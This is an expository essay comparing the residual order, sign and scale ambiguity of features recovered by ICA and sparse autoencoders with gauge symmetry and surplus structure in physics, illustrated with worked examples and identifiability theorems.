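# Gauge symmetry, surplus structure and the order, sign and scale of neural network features

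## What identification leaves open: order, sign and scale

Physical theories often contain quantities that could take other values without changing anything we can measure. The electric potential is the textbook example. Raising it by ten volts everywhere leaves every force, current and meter reading the same. Philosophers of physics call the part of a formalism that goes beyond the facts "surplus structure". Changes that affect only this part are gauge symmetries, in the broad sense of the term.

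A similar ambiguity arises in the study of artificial neural networks. To understand how a network works, researchers try to split its internal activity into features, components that each stand for something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical form. Even at best, their statistical methods leave the order, sign and scale of these features undetermined. If researchers renumber the features, reverse which direction of one counts as positive, or measure another in larger units, the new account fits the network's activity exactly as well as the old one.

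### Activation vectors and the linear feature model

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called the layer's activation vector for that input and written x. In a large language model, every layer produces one activation vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word). These vectors usually have between 1,024 and 4,096 entries in leading models, according to *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025). The entries are hard to interpret one by one because a single entry tends to respond to several unrelated things.

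Researchers therefore suppose that x is a weighted sum:

x = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ = Da

Each dᵢ is a direction, a vector with as many entries as x that stays the same for every input. The coefficient aᵢ is a number that varies with the input and measures how strongly feature i is present. A feature consists of a direction and its coefficient on every input. The dictionary D is the matrix whose columns are the directions, and a is the column vector of the n coefficients. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a sentence in which a language model has to supply the word "burglary". At some layer, the activation vector would be a "muddy footprint" direction times its coefficient, plus a "broken window" direction times its coefficient, plus the terms for any other features present in the sentence.

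This account of how networks work is a hypothesis. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare results with. The theorems below therefore assume that activation vectors x arise as Da, and concern how much of D and a can then be recovered from x alone.

One popular tool for the job is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the activation vectors of the network being studied. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) describe the standard design in *Position*. An encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a function that sets most of the entries to zero, which gives a. A decoder then multiplies a by D and adds another constant vector. Training adjusts both matrices and both constant vectors to bring the decoder's output close to x, while a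 penalty discourages non-zero coefficients. The TopK variant drops the penalty and instead keeps only the k largest coefficients for each input, setting the others to zero. The dictionary usually has more directions than x has entries. For instance, in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 4,096 directions, 80 of them active at a time, on one layer of Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B.

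Independent component analysis (ICA) is an older statistical method for the same equation. In the standard illustration, two loudspeakers in a room play different music and two microphones each record a mixture. ICA recovers the two pieces of music from the recordings, without information about where the loudspeakers stood, by assuming that the pieces are statistically independent, so that the value of one at a given moment carries no information about the other. For a network, the recordings correspond to the entries of x and the pieces of music to the coefficients. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied ICA to three language models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B), using a million activation vectors for each layer. They subtracted the mean, "whitened" the vectors (rescaled them so that the spread is the same in every direction), and searched for the rotation that makes the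 resulting coordinates look as unlike a Gaussian (a bell curve) as possible.

### Gaussian coefficients and Comon's theorem

ICA searches for non-Gaussian coordinates because variances and correlations cannot fully determine the features. Whitening uses all the information they contain. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) explains that this leaves an orthogonal matrix unknown, that is, a rotation with or without a reflection. For two features, this amounts to a single unknown angle.

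Suppose that the two coefficients are independent Gaussians with variance one. The probability of finding the pair near (a₁, a₂) is then proportional to exp(−(a₁² + a₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. A scatter plot of many inputs is a round cloud. Turn it by thirty degrees and it is the same cloud, and the coordinates along the turned axes are again two independent Gaussians. In symbols, for any rotation Q,

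x = Da = (DQ⁻¹)(Qa),

and Qa has exactly the same distribution as a. No quantity of data can single out the right angle, because every angle predicts the same data.

The rotation angle is identifiable if the coefficients are not Gaussian. If two coefficients are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, their scatter plot is a filled square. Rotating it by forty-five degrees stands the square on a corner, so when one coordinate is near its maximum, the other must be near zero. The rotated coordinates are therefore not independent, and requiring independence rules them out.

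The French signal-processing researcher Pierre Comon turned this into a theorem in 1994. In Forré's version, suppose that the same x has two descriptions, Da and D′a′, each possibly with a constant vector added. Suppose further that

- D and D′ are both square and invertible, so that there are as many features as entries of x;
- in both descriptions the coefficients are mutually independent, and none of them is constant;
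- in at least one of the descriptions, at most one coefficient is Gaussian.

Then D′ = DPS, where P is a permutation matrix (it reorders the columns of D) and S is an invertible diagonal matrix (it multiplies each column by its own non-zero number). The coefficients agree on every input, apart from the matching reordering and rescaling and a constant shift. Subtracting the mean from the data removes the shift.

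Identification allows one Gaussian coefficient but not two. If an alternative description spread a single Gaussian over two coefficients, both would depend on the same random quantity, so they could not be independent. A second Gaussian can cancel this dependence exactly, as happens when the round cloud is rotated. Two Gaussian coefficients are therefore enough to leave the angle undetermined again, even if every other condition for identification holds.

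*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) extends Comon's theorem to concept directions in a network's embeddings, where its conditions are demanding. Chen and colleagues expect language models to represent more features than x has entries, which is known as superposition, and D is then not square. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) partly covers this case. If no coefficient is Gaussian and no two columns of D lie on the same line, the data still determine D up to the order and scale of its columns. They do not determine a, because when D has more columns than rows, many different a give the same x. Independence seems the more doubtful condition. Muddy footprints and broken windows appear in the same stories, so features for them are unlikely to be independent.

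An ICA program often returns an answer whether or not the conditions hold, and sometimes it fails to converge. Liu and Han obtained an acceptable fit for 10 of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, but they had to normalise the length of the vectors first and accept a fit once about 95 per cent of its components had stopped changing.

### Sparse coefficients

Sparse autoencoders rely on a different assumption, that only a few features are active on any one input, so each input has at most k non-zero coefficients. This assumption supports two uniqueness claims that are easy to confuse. One is about the coefficients when the dictionary is known, and the other is about the dictionary itself.

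The relevant quantity for a known dictionary is its spark, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with every weight non-zero, equals zero. For example, the directions (3,4), (1,0) and (0,1) in the plane have a spark of 3, because no two are multiples of each other and any three vectors in a plane are dependent. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the standard theorem that if x has a code with fewer non-zero coefficients than half the spark, every other code for x has more non-zero coefficients. Half the spark is 1.5 here, so the theorem covers codes with one non-zero coefficient. The vector (3,4) has such a code, one times the direction (3,4), and its other codes, such as three times (1,0) plus four times (0,1), all use more coefficients. The vector (2,4) has no unique sparsest code. It can be written as (3,4) minus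 (1,0), as twice (1,0) plus four times (0,1), or as a combination of (3,4) and (0,1), each with two non-zero coefficients.

To prove this, suppose two different codes, each with at most k non-zero coefficients, gave the same x. Their difference would be a non-zero vector with at most 2k non-zero entries that D sends to zero, which is impossible if the spark is above 2k. Computing the spark is NP-hard, as Wang and colleagues note, and no known method is practical for large dictionaries, so researchers use cruder tests for dictionaries with thousands of columns.

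When the dictionary is unknown as well, the simplest case is k = 1, which Hillar and Sommer (2011) work through first in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* Each activation vector is then a multiple of a single dictionary direction, so the data lie on n lines through the origin. Any other dictionary of n directions that reproduces the data with k = 1 must also have one direction on each line. Only the order of the lines and the length and sign of the direction on each can differ. For larger k, the data lie on planes or higher-dimensional flats, one for each combination of active features. The proof is harder, but it still identifies the lines from how these flats intersect.

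Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires the spark condition (no two codes with at most k non-zero coefficients give the same x) and enough sufficiently varied data. Under these conditions, any other description of the data with the same number of features, at most k of them active per data point, has the same features and coefficients as the original up to order and non-zero scaling. The number of features must be limited because a dictionary with as many columns as there are data points could copy the data. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extends the result to noisy data, with an error in the recovered directions that grows in proportion to the noise.

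With 16 features and 3 active at a time, there are 560 possible combinations. Hillar and Sommer's explicit construction identifies the features from 3 × 560² = 940,800 vectors, while random draws succeed with probability one given four vectors for each combination, or 2,240 in all. Song and colleagues tested a problem of this size, using 50,000 artificial data points in eight dimensions generated from a known dictionary. They paired each learned direction with a true one and averaged the absolute cosine of the angle between them, a measure that ignores order, sign and length. TopK autoencoders scored 0.97 out of 1 and the standard design 0.63. A practical method can therefore come close to what the theorem allows, at least when the number of features and the number active at a time are known.

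The dictionary that Wang and colleagues trained on Gemma has 4,096 features, 80 of them active at a time, so more than 10¹⁶⁹ combinations are possible. No collection of text could supply four examples of each, let alone eighty-one. The theorem's counts are sufficient but not necessary, and real activations surely use only a tiny part of the combinations, so identification may need far fewer examples. But the theorem does not cover such a dictionary, and separately trained autoencoders disagree by more than order and scale.

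Uniqueness of the dictionary D and uniqueness of the coefficients a do not imply each other. If D is square and invertible, every x has exactly one a, but any other invertible matrix reproduces the data just as exactly with its own coefficients. Conversely, Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs x equally well but activates different features on some inputs. Two research teams could then agree on every direction and still disagree about which features a given sentence contains. The spark condition in Hillar and Sommer's theorem excludes this, which is why their conclusion covers both D and a.

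### The residual group

Comon's theorem and the sparse one assume different things and arrive at the same remainder. When identification has succeeded as fully as it can, one may still replace

D by DPS and a by S⁻¹P⁻¹a,

with P any permutation matrix and S any invertible diagonal matrix. Multiplying out gives DPS S⁻¹P⁻¹a = Da, so x does not change. The entries of S may be negative, so sign flips are among the rescalings.

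Neither more data nor a better algorithm would remove this ambiguity. Independent coefficients remain independent when they are reordered and rescaled. Each is also zero on exactly the same inputs as before, so sparsity is unchanged. If one description satisfies the assumptions, all the others do too, so the assumptions cannot be used to choose among them.

The transformations PS form a group because applying one after another gives a transformation of the same kind, and each has an inverse. The orbit of a description is the set of all descriptions that the group can turn it into, which is what Garfinkle and Hillar mean by "a single orbit of solutions". An invariant is a quantity that has the same value for every description in an orbit. The activation vector x and the number of features are invariants, but the coefficient of feature 1 on a given input is not. *Independent mechanism analysis,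 a new concept?* (2021) expresses the same idea with an equivalence relation instead of a group. Two descriptions are equivalent if rescaling and reordering turn one into the other, and identifying the model means finding the right equivalence class.

Every orbit is infinite, because S can contain any non-zero numbers. Most methods fix the scale by convention. ICA usually sets the variance of each coefficient to one, and sparse autoencoders commonly give each direction length one. Neither convention fixes the signs or the order. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose the signs of n features and n! ways to order them, so 2ⁿn! descriptions remain, or 48 for three features. Nelson and colleagues allow for these differences by defining the identifiability of sparse autoencoders as agreement, within a small error, up to a "signed permutation".

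Many sparse autoencoders also allow no negative coefficients, because the functions in their encoders set such values to zero. Chen and colleagues defend this because the opposite of a feature's direction would often stand for a different or even contradictory concept. Flipping a direction would now make its coefficients negative, so only the n! orderings remain. There are six orderings for three features, and for a dictionary of 4,096 features the number of orderings has about 13,000 digits. The restriction has a drawback. Nelson and colleagues cite a finding that trained dictionaries often contain a direction and, as a separate entry, a near copy of its opposite.

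### Two features on three inputs

A small example illustrates the whole group of changes to order, sign and scale. Suppose activation vectors have two entries, and ICA, run on a large number of inputs, has identified two features with directions (3,4) and (1,0). The coefficients are (2,0) on input A, (0,5) on input B and (1,−1) on input C. Input A thus has the activation vector 2 × (3,4) = (6,8), and input C has (3,4) − (1,0) = (2,4).

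We can redescribe the same example by changing the order, scale and sign of its features. We swap the order of the two features, shrink the direction (3,4) to a fifth of its length, giving (0.6,0.8), and reverse (1,0) to (−1,0). To compensate, we multiply the coefficients of the shrunken direction by five and change the sign of those of the reversed direction.

| Input | Activation vector | Coefficients on (3,4) and (1,0) | Coefficients on (−1,0) and (0.6,0.8) |
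|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6,8) | (2,0) | (0,10) |
| B | (5,0) | (0,5) | (−5,0) |
| C | (2,4) | (1,−1) | (1,5) |

In the group's notation, P is the swap and S has −1 and 1/5 on its diagonal. For input C the new description gives 1 × (−1,0) + 5 × (0.6,0.8) = (−1,0) + (3,4) = (2,4), as before. Both directions in the new description have length one. Eight descriptions have this property, because each direction can have either sign and the two can come in either order. Each of the eight has at least one negative coefficient, because the feature along (1,0) has coefficients of opposite sign on B and C. An autoencoder that forbids negative coefficients would need a third direction, (−1,0), alongside (1,0).

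The feature along (3,4) has strength 2 on input A in one description and 10 in the other, and feature 1 is active on A in one but not in the other. The activation vectors fit both descriptions equally well, just as meter readings fit any choice of zero point for the electric potential. Physicists conclude that the potential's zero point is a matter of description. Are the differences between the last two columns of the table surplus in the same sense?

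## Gauge symmetry and surplus structure in physics

### The electric potential

The electric potential at a point is the energy per unit of charge that a charged particle would have there. The French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson introduced it into the theory of stationary charges in 1813. The force on a unit charge in a given direction equals the rate at which the potential falls in that direction. If two metal plates stand ten centimetres apart, one at 0 volts and the other at 9, the potential between them changes by 90 volts per metre. Adding 100 volts everywhere puts the plates at 100 and 109 volts, but the rate is still 90 volts per metre, so the force on a charge between them is the same.

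James Clerk Maxwell concluded from an experiment of Michael Faraday's that the electric potential is "a mere scientific concept", which nobody had reason to regard as a physical state (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics*, 2025). When the outer surface of a hollow metal vessel is charged and discharged, the potential of objects completely enclosed in it rises and falls with the vessel's. An earthed wire passed through a hole can prove this, but without the wire the changes have no effect on the objects. Raising the temperature inside the vessel would burn its contents, even though temperature has the same mathematical role in the theory of heat as the potential has in electrostatics.

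The earthed wire responds to a real change. Charging the vessel changes the potential difference between the objects inside and the earth, and that difference can drive a current. The objects respond only to potential differences among themselves, so a rise they all share does not affect them. If 100 volts were added everywhere, including to the earth, no potential difference would change and not even the wire would respond. The addition changes only the description, so it is a gauge symmetry in the broad sense.

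### A separate change at every point

The 100 volts are a single number for all places and times. Electromagnetism as a whole allows far more freedom. Its potential A_μ consists of four numbers at each point of spacetime, one for each value of the index μ, which stands for time or one of the three directions of space. The time component is the electric potential. The other three make up the vector potential, which Maxwell introduced to describe how changing magnetic fields produce currents. The forces depend on the field strength,

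F_μν = ∂_μA_ν − ∂_νA_μ,

where ∂_μ means the rate of change along μ. Exchanging the two indices only reverses the sign, so F_μν contains six independent numbers, the strengths of the electric and magnetic fields in the three directions of space.

Now take any smooth function λ of place and time, and replace

A_μ by A_μ + ∂_μλ.

The field strength changes by ∂_μ∂_νλ − ∂_ν∂_μλ, which is zero because the order of differentiation does not matter. The uniform rise of 100 volts corresponds to λ = 100t, where t is time, but λ can be any smooth function of position and time. Such a change, which we can make independently at each point of spacetime, is called a local gauge transformation.

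A uniform magnetic field shows what such a transformation alters. A field of strength B along the z axis can be described by a vector potential with x and y components (−By/2, Bx/2), or by one with components (0, Bx). Adding the gradient of λ = Bxy/2 to the first potential gives the second, and both satisfy ∂_xA_y − ∂_yA_x = B. The arrows of the first potential circulate around the point x = y = 0, while those of the second are parallel to the y axis and vanish where x = 0. The magnetic field is the same everywhere, so the central point and the line come from the choice of potential, not from the field.

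Because λ can vary in time, Maxwell's equations do not determine the potential's future. If λ is zero until noon and varies afterwards, the old and new potentials agree before noon and differ in the afternoon, yet both satisfy the equations. If the potential were a physical quantity, its whole history up to noon would therefore be compatible with infinitely many futures. The field strength's present value, together with the charges and currents, does fix its future. Philosophers usually take the indeterminism as a sign that something is wrong with this interpretation of the potential, since nothing observable is undetermined.

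### Three readings of the potential

The philosopher of physics Michael Redhead introduced the term "surplus structure" in 1975 and applied it at length to gauge symmetry in an essay in a 2003 collection. In his view, two potentials related by a gauge transformation represent the same physical state, and any difference between them is surplus.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as one of three interpretations of a potential, called significant, surplus and scaffolding. Each has a serious difficulty.

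On the significant reading, the potential describes a real feature of the world, as the field strength does. This is the literal way to read a theory that assigns numbers to points of spacetime, but it implies facts that nobody could discover. Maxwell held that the vector potential satisfies ∂₁A₁ + ∂₂A₂ + ∂₃A₃ = 0, now called the Coulomb gauge condition. This implies that the electric potential here depends on where every charge in the universe is at this moment. George FitzGerald preferred another condition, now called the Lorenz condition, under which waves in the potentials travel at the speed of light. If the potential is real, there should be a fact about which condition holds. But a gauge transformation can turn a potential that satisfies the Lorenz condition into one that does not, without changing any measurement.

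Physicists cannot even name a single value of the potential by its role in the theory, because each value has exactly the same role as all its gauge transforms. By contrast, they can define a newton as the force that accelerates one kilogram by one metre per second squared, and a unit of current by the force between two wires.

The surplus reading, which Redhead held, keeps the potential in the theory but counts it as an idle part. This reading does not easily explain why the potential has been so useful. In 1928 the German mathematician Hermann Weyl proposed that a theory of charged quantum matter should keep its form under local gauge transformations, and showed that such a theory needs an electromagnetic potential. In 1954 Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills extended the requirement to transformations that exchange types of particle. Physicists then used it to construct the Standard Model,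 the current theory of the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces. If gauge transformations only change how a physical state is described, it is puzzling that they are such a good guide to which forces exist. Redhead himself wrote of a "mysterious, even mystical, Platonist–Pythagorean role" for pure mathematics in physics.

The word "scaffolding" comes from the German physicist Heinrich Hertz. If the potential is scaffolding, it is not part of the theory's content, just as the Latin letters and decimal numbers in a textbook are not. Anyone who defends this reading has to show that the theory can be stated without the potential. Hertz and the English engineer Oliver Heaviside did this for Maxwell's theory by rewriting its equations with only the field strength, the charges and the currents. By the end of the nineteenth century most physicists accepted the two versions as equivalent. Quantum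 mechanics reopened the question, because charged quantum particles can respond to more than the field strength at their own location.

### The Aharonov–Bohm effect

Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm predicted this response in 1959. They started from the standard experiment in which particles pass through two slits and form a pattern of bright and dark bands on a screen. In quantum mechanics, each route contributes a wave with a phase, an angle that marks where the wave is in its cycle. Many particles land where the waves from the two slits arrive in phase. Aharonov and Bohm imagined using charged particles and placing a long, perfectly shielded coil between the two routes. A current through the coil creates a magnetic field only inside it, so the field strength is zero everywhere the particles can go. The bands should still move when the current changes.

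The potential accounts for the shift. Along each route it turns the phase by the sum (more exactly the integral) of A_μ over the route, in units that absorb the particle's charge. The position of the bands depends on the difference between the two turns. A gauge transformation adds the same amount to both, namely the value of λ at the end of the route minus its value at the start, so the difference does not change. It equals the integral of A_μ around the closed loop that the two routes form, and this integral equals the magnetic flux inside the coil. If the flux gives half a turn, bright bands appear where the dark ones were. If it gives a full turn, the original pattern returns. The measurable quantity is therefore the phase factor

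exp(i ∮ A_μ dx^μ),

which records the turn but ignores whole revolutions. Physicists call it the holonomy of the loop.

The same calculation shows why no gauge transformation can reduce the potential outside the coil to zero. If A_μ were equal to ∂_μλ there, its integral around the loop would be the total change in λ, which is zero because λ returns to its starting value. But the integral equals the flux in the coil, which is not zero, so no such λ exists.

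Outside the coil, different currents produce the same field strength, F_μν = 0, but potentials in different orbits. The field strength is invariant but cannot distinguish these orbits, so it is not a complete set of invariants in this region. The phase factors of all the loops do form a complete set. They fix the potential up to a gauge transformation, provided that λ may change by a whole number of turns around a loop, which does not alter any phase. They also determine F_μν, since the phase factor of a very small loop gives the field strength through it. In a region without holes, the field strength is enough, because the flux through a loop determines its phase factor.

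Experimenters have reported the shift since 1960, but it does not prove that the potential is real. The prediction assumes an infinitely long coil and perfect shielding, so what laboratory experiments show is open to dispute. The American physicist Bryce DeWitt suggested in 1962 that the magnetic field inside the coil might act on the particles from a distance. The prediction also treats the electromagnetic field as classical and the particles as quantum, whereas the actual field is quantum too. Richard Feynman considered the vector potential real. He counted a field as real if one must specify it at a particle's position to work out the particle's motion without action at a distance. A defender of the scaffolding reading can answer that the phase factors pass a similar test and are gauge invariant.

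This answer has a drawback, because phase factors belong to loops rather than points. The ring-shaped region around the coil can be divided into two overlapping C-shaped halves. No loop inside either half encircles the coil, so all the phase factors in each half are trivial whatever the current. The phase factors in the two halves therefore do not determine the flux in the coil. Philosophers call a theory separable if the states of a region's parts determine the state of the whole, so a theory of loops alone is not separable.

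### Why local fields need gauge transformations

The gauge transformations that join the two halves contain the missing information. We can picture a circle of possible phases attached to each point of spacetime, like a clock face with no numbers. To describe a particle's phase at a point, we have to choose a zero on the circle there. The potential specifies how the zeros at neighbouring points line up, and a gauge transformation moves the zeros by an amount that can vary from point to point.

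Each half of the ring has zero field strength and no hole, so we can choose the zeros to make the potential vanish throughout that half. The halves overlap in two places, on opposite sides of the coil. In each overlap, a gauge transformation relates the two sets of zeros. It must be a constant rotation, since the potential is zero in both descriptions. If the zeros agree in one overlap and differ by an angle θ in the other, a phase that travels once around the ring comes back turned by θ, which is the effect of the flux in the coil.

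Constant rotations matter to the description, although they seem the most dispensable gauge transformations because their derivative is zero and they leave A_μ unchanged. If we ignored them, every strength of current would have the same description, with zero potential in both halves. Keeping them gives a theory that is both gauge invariant and separable.

Nguyen, Teh and Wells (2017), in *Why surplus structure is not superfluous*, argue that structure physicists call redundant can also be essential. They hold that a gauge theory should cover all physically relevant fields, including fields on spaces with a complicated shape. It should also be local, meaning that joining fields on small, simple patches yields every field on a larger space. They conclude that a theory can meet both requirements only if it contains all the gauge transformations between potentials, and not just the information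 about which potentials are equivalent.

Their main example is the magnetic monopole that Paul Dirac described, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole. Magnetic flux would leave it in all directions, so the total flux through a sphere around it would not be zero. No single potential can cover such a sphere. If one did, the flux through the northern half would equal the integral of the potential along the equator, and the flux through the southern half would equal the same integral taken in the opposite direction, so the two would cancel. Physicists therefore use one potential on the sphere without its south pole and another on the sphere without its north pole. Where these regions overlap, a gauge transformation relates the two potentials. Around the equator, the phase of this transformation must return to its starting value, so it makes a whole number of turns, n. This winding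 number equals the total flux divided by 2π, and it is the charge of the monopole.

The example shows that we cannot treat gauge-related potentials as different physical states. The potentials on the two patches disagree at the equator, and they describe one field only because a gauge transformation connects them. The example gives weaker support for including every gauge transformation. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a theory with only one transformation between any two potentials could not produce all the possible charges. But the difference between the two potentials fixes the number of turns, so a different charge needs a different pair of potentials. The transformations between a given pair differ only by a constant rotation. The ring around the coil gives stronger support, because there only the constant rotations distinguish one current from another.

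When charged matter is present, these rotations are also the symmetries that physicists connect with the conservation of electric charge, through a theorem that Emmy Noether proved in 1918. Nguyen and colleagues mention this connection too.

### The broad and the strict sense of "gauge"

Physicists and philosophers use "gauge" in more than one way, and an argument about one use may not apply to another. In the broad sense, a gauge theory is any theory in which different descriptions can represent the same physical situation. In the strict sense, the word applies to electromagnetism and its generalisations, such as Yang–Mills theories, in which the transformations between equivalent descriptions can vary from point to point.

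Weatherall (2015), in *Understanding Gauge*, argues that a gauge theory in the strict sense need not have surplus structure. His test uses isomorphisms, the structure-preserving correspondences between mathematical objects that have the same form. A theory probably has surplus structure if it contains two models that are not isomorphic but that we take to represent exactly the same situation.

The test gives different results for different formulations of electromagnetism. In one formulation, a model consists of spacetime and a potential, and two models are isomorphic only if a symmetry of spacetime carries one potential exactly onto the other. This formulation has excess structure, because a model whose potential is zero everywhere and a model with potential ∂_μλ, where λ varies from place to place, both represent empty space with no field but are generally not isomorphic. In another formulation,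 a model consists of a phase circle at each point of spacetime (together called a principal bundle) and a rule, called a connection, for comparing phases on neighbouring circles. No circle has a marked zero, and a potential appears only once a zero is chosen on each circle. A gauge transformation rotates the circles and carries the connection along with them, so it is an isomorphism. By Weatherall's test this formulation has no excess structure, even though it is the form in which electromagnetism serves as the model for gauge theories in the strict sense. He reaches the same conclusion about Yang–Mills theories and general relativity.

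Weatherall first claimed to prove that the connection formulation was equivalent to the one that uses only the field strength, but he found an error in the proof after a paper by Nguyen and colleagues prompted him to check it. The two are not equivalent, because the constant rotations are symmetries in the first formulation and have no counterpart in the second. His main conclusion still holds, and the correction suggests, more surprisingly, that the connection formulation has less structure than the field-strength formulation.

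Bradley and Weatherall (2019), in *On Representational Redundancy, Surplus Structure, and the Hole Argument*, explain how more transformations can mean less structure. Suppose we represent compass directions by arrows in a flat plane where lengths and angles are not defined. Any non-zero arrow can stand for north, and any arrow that does not lie along the same line can stand for east. If we add lengths and angles to the plane and use arrows of length one, east must be one of the two such arrows at right angles to north. If we also mark one arrow as north and another as east, no choice remains. Each addition gives the plane more structure and removes some of its symmetries.

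They accept that a theory of local fields needs all the gauge transformations, but deny that these are surplus structure. Keeping only one transformation for each pair of potentials would require marking a zero on every phase circle, which adds structure and cannot be done smoothly around a monopole. So on their account the constant rotations are necessary because the phase circles have no marked zero.

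Bradley and Weatherall contrast this with an example from the philosopher James Ladyman, in which someone models a gas with coloured billiard balls although the gas particles have no colour. A model with red balls differs from a model with blue balls, but nothing in the gas corresponds to that difference, so here the variety of descriptions does come from surplus structure.

Someone who treats the two feature descriptions in the earlier table as rival accounts of the network, at most one of which can be right, treats their differences in order, sign and scale as surplus, as Ladyman's modeller treats the colour of the billiard balls. For someone who counts reordered, reversed and rescaled descriptions as isomorphic, the descriptions have no excess structure by Weatherall's test. Gauge symmetry in the broad sense is enough for either attitude. The strict sense would require something like a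 separate choice at each point and a rule for comparing the choices.

### Particle labels and the order of features

In physics, the closest case to the ordering of features is that of identical particles. French and Rickles, in *Understanding Permutation Symmetry*, introduce it with two balls, a and b, in a box with a left and a right half. If the balls are ordinary objects, there are four arrangements: a on the left and b on the right, the reverse, both on the left, and both on the right. If all four are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/4.

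Quantum particles of the same kind follow different statistics, because exchanging two of them does not produce a new arrangement. Two photons have three possible arrangements, each with a probability of 1/3: one on each side, both on the left, or both on the right. Photons are bosons, which can share a state. Electrons are fermions, which cannot share a state, so there must be one on each side. The chance of finding one particle on each side is therefore 1/2 for ordinary balls, 1/3 for bosons and 1 for fermions.

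The labels a and b remain in the mathematics even so. Write L(a)R(b) for the state with a on the left and b on the right. When there is one particle on each side, the state of two bosons is

L(a)R(b) + L(b)R(a),

and the state of two fermions is

L(a)R(b) − L(b)R(a).

Exchanging the labels leaves the boson state unchanged and multiplies the fermion state by −1, an overall sign that does not affect the result of any measurement. More generally, physicists require every measurable quantity to have the same average value before and after an exchange of identical particles. French and Rickles call this requirement permutation invariance.

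With three or more particles, the labelled mathematics also allows kinds of particle that are neither bosons nor fermions, would have their own statistics, and don't seem to occur in nature. Physicists exclude them with an extra assumption, the symmetrisation postulate, which allows only states that exchanging two particles leaves unchanged or multiplies by −1. French and Rickles note that one can regard the unused part of the mathematics as surplus structure in Redhead's sense, and that such structure often indicates a gauge freedom.

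Numbering features is as arbitrary as labeling electrons a and b. But electrons have identical mass, charge and spin, while features have no comparable properties in common. The two features in the earlier example had directions (3,4) and (1,0), so they are easy to tell apart. They resemble the two sides of a coin, which French and Rickles use as an example of something that is not permutation symmetric, because heads and tails are observably different. We can rename the sides without changing how the coin landed, but turning it over gives a different outcome.

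The same holds for the features on input A, where the coefficients were (2,0) and the activation vector was (6,8). If we exchange the coefficients and keep the directions fixed, the activation vector becomes 0 × (3,4) + 2 × (1,0) = (2,0). This exchange changes the network's activity, unlike an exchange of two electrons, which changes nothing.

How we count exchanges also matters for particles but not for features. Counting two arrangements that differ only by an exchange of particles as one state instead of two changes a probability from 1/4 to 1/3, which experiments can detect. No prediction about activation vectors depends on whether we count the orderings of a dictionary as one description or many. Permutation invariance is therefore a substantive claim about electrons and photons, but for features it is close to a trivial fact about naming.

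### Weyl's theory of length and the scale of features

The sign of a feature resembles handedness in physics, the difference between a left and a right glove. The closest physical case for its scale is Weyl's 1918 theory, which gave gauge symmetry its name.

Weyl started from Einstein's general theory of relativity. In that theory, one can compare the directions of two distant arrows only by carrying one to the other, and the result depends on the path. An arrow carried around a closed loop through a gravitational field may come back pointing in a new direction, but its length never changes, so one can compare lengths at distant places directly. Weyl found it unsatisfactory to treat direction and length so differently. In his theory, one can compare lengths directly only between neighbouring points, and anyone who wants to state lengths in numbers has to choose a unit, or gauge, at every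 point.

Choosing units separately at each point is harmless in itself. A surveyor could use metres in one town and feet in the next, and all her results would survive as long as she recorded the conversion factor at the border. In Weyl's theory four numbers A_μ at each point have this role, since they say how lengths at neighbouring points compare. The metric g_μν, which gives lengths and angles, depends on the unit as well. A small change of unit, by an amount α that may differ from point to point, replaces

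g_μν by (1 + α)g_μν and A_μ by A_μ + ∂_μα.

The second rule is the same as the one for the electromagnetic potential. Weyl proposed that the two quantities are the same, so that electromagnetism would be part of the geometry of spacetime, as gravity already was. The field strength F_μν is then independent of the choice of units, and he observed that Maxwell's equations are the simplest equations that also have this property.

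The identification also means that when the surveyor travels through several towns and back to the first, the product of her conversion factors, which should be one, can differ from one in Weyl's theory. No choice of units can remove this difference. Wherever the electromagnetic field strength is non-zero, a measuring rod that travels around a loop could return with a different length from a rod that stayed behind. In general relativity the metric governs clocks as well as rods, so a clock's rate would also depend on its path.

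Einstein objected that atoms behave otherwise. An atom emits light at certain frequencies and so serves as a small clock. Hydrogen atoms reach a laboratory after very different histories, but they emit at the same sharp frequencies. If their rates depended on the fields they had passed through, the frequencies would be smeared out. Physicists generally rejected the theory on empirical grounds. Einstein's objection concerned an invariant of the theory, the mismatch of lengths after a round trip, which should have been observable. It did not challenge the freedom to choose units.

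Weyl rescued the mathematics in 1928 by applying it to the phases of charged quantum particles instead of their lengths. The Aharonov–Bohm effect displays just such a mismatch of phase after a round trip. The transformations kept the name "gauge", although they no longer involved measuring scales.

The features of a network are like Weyl's points in that we can choose each feature's unit independently of the others. But unlike Weyl's theory, which has a rule for carrying a length from one point to its neighbours, the model x = Da has no rule for carrying the unit of "muddy footprint" over to "broken window". Without such a rule, we cannot carry a unit around a loop and check whether it returns changed, so nothing in the model corresponds to the potential or the field strength.

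### Constant and discrete changes

Inputs resemble points of spacetime in that a coefficient has a value on every input, as a field has a value at every point, but a feature's scale cannot vary from one input to the next. Suppose we multiplied the coefficient of the feature along (3,4) by five on input A and by seven on input C. To keep both activation vectors the same, we would have to divide the direction by five for A and by seven for C, but the linear model gives each feature a single direction for all inputs. For the same reason, we cannot reverse a feature, or exchange it with another, on only some inputs.

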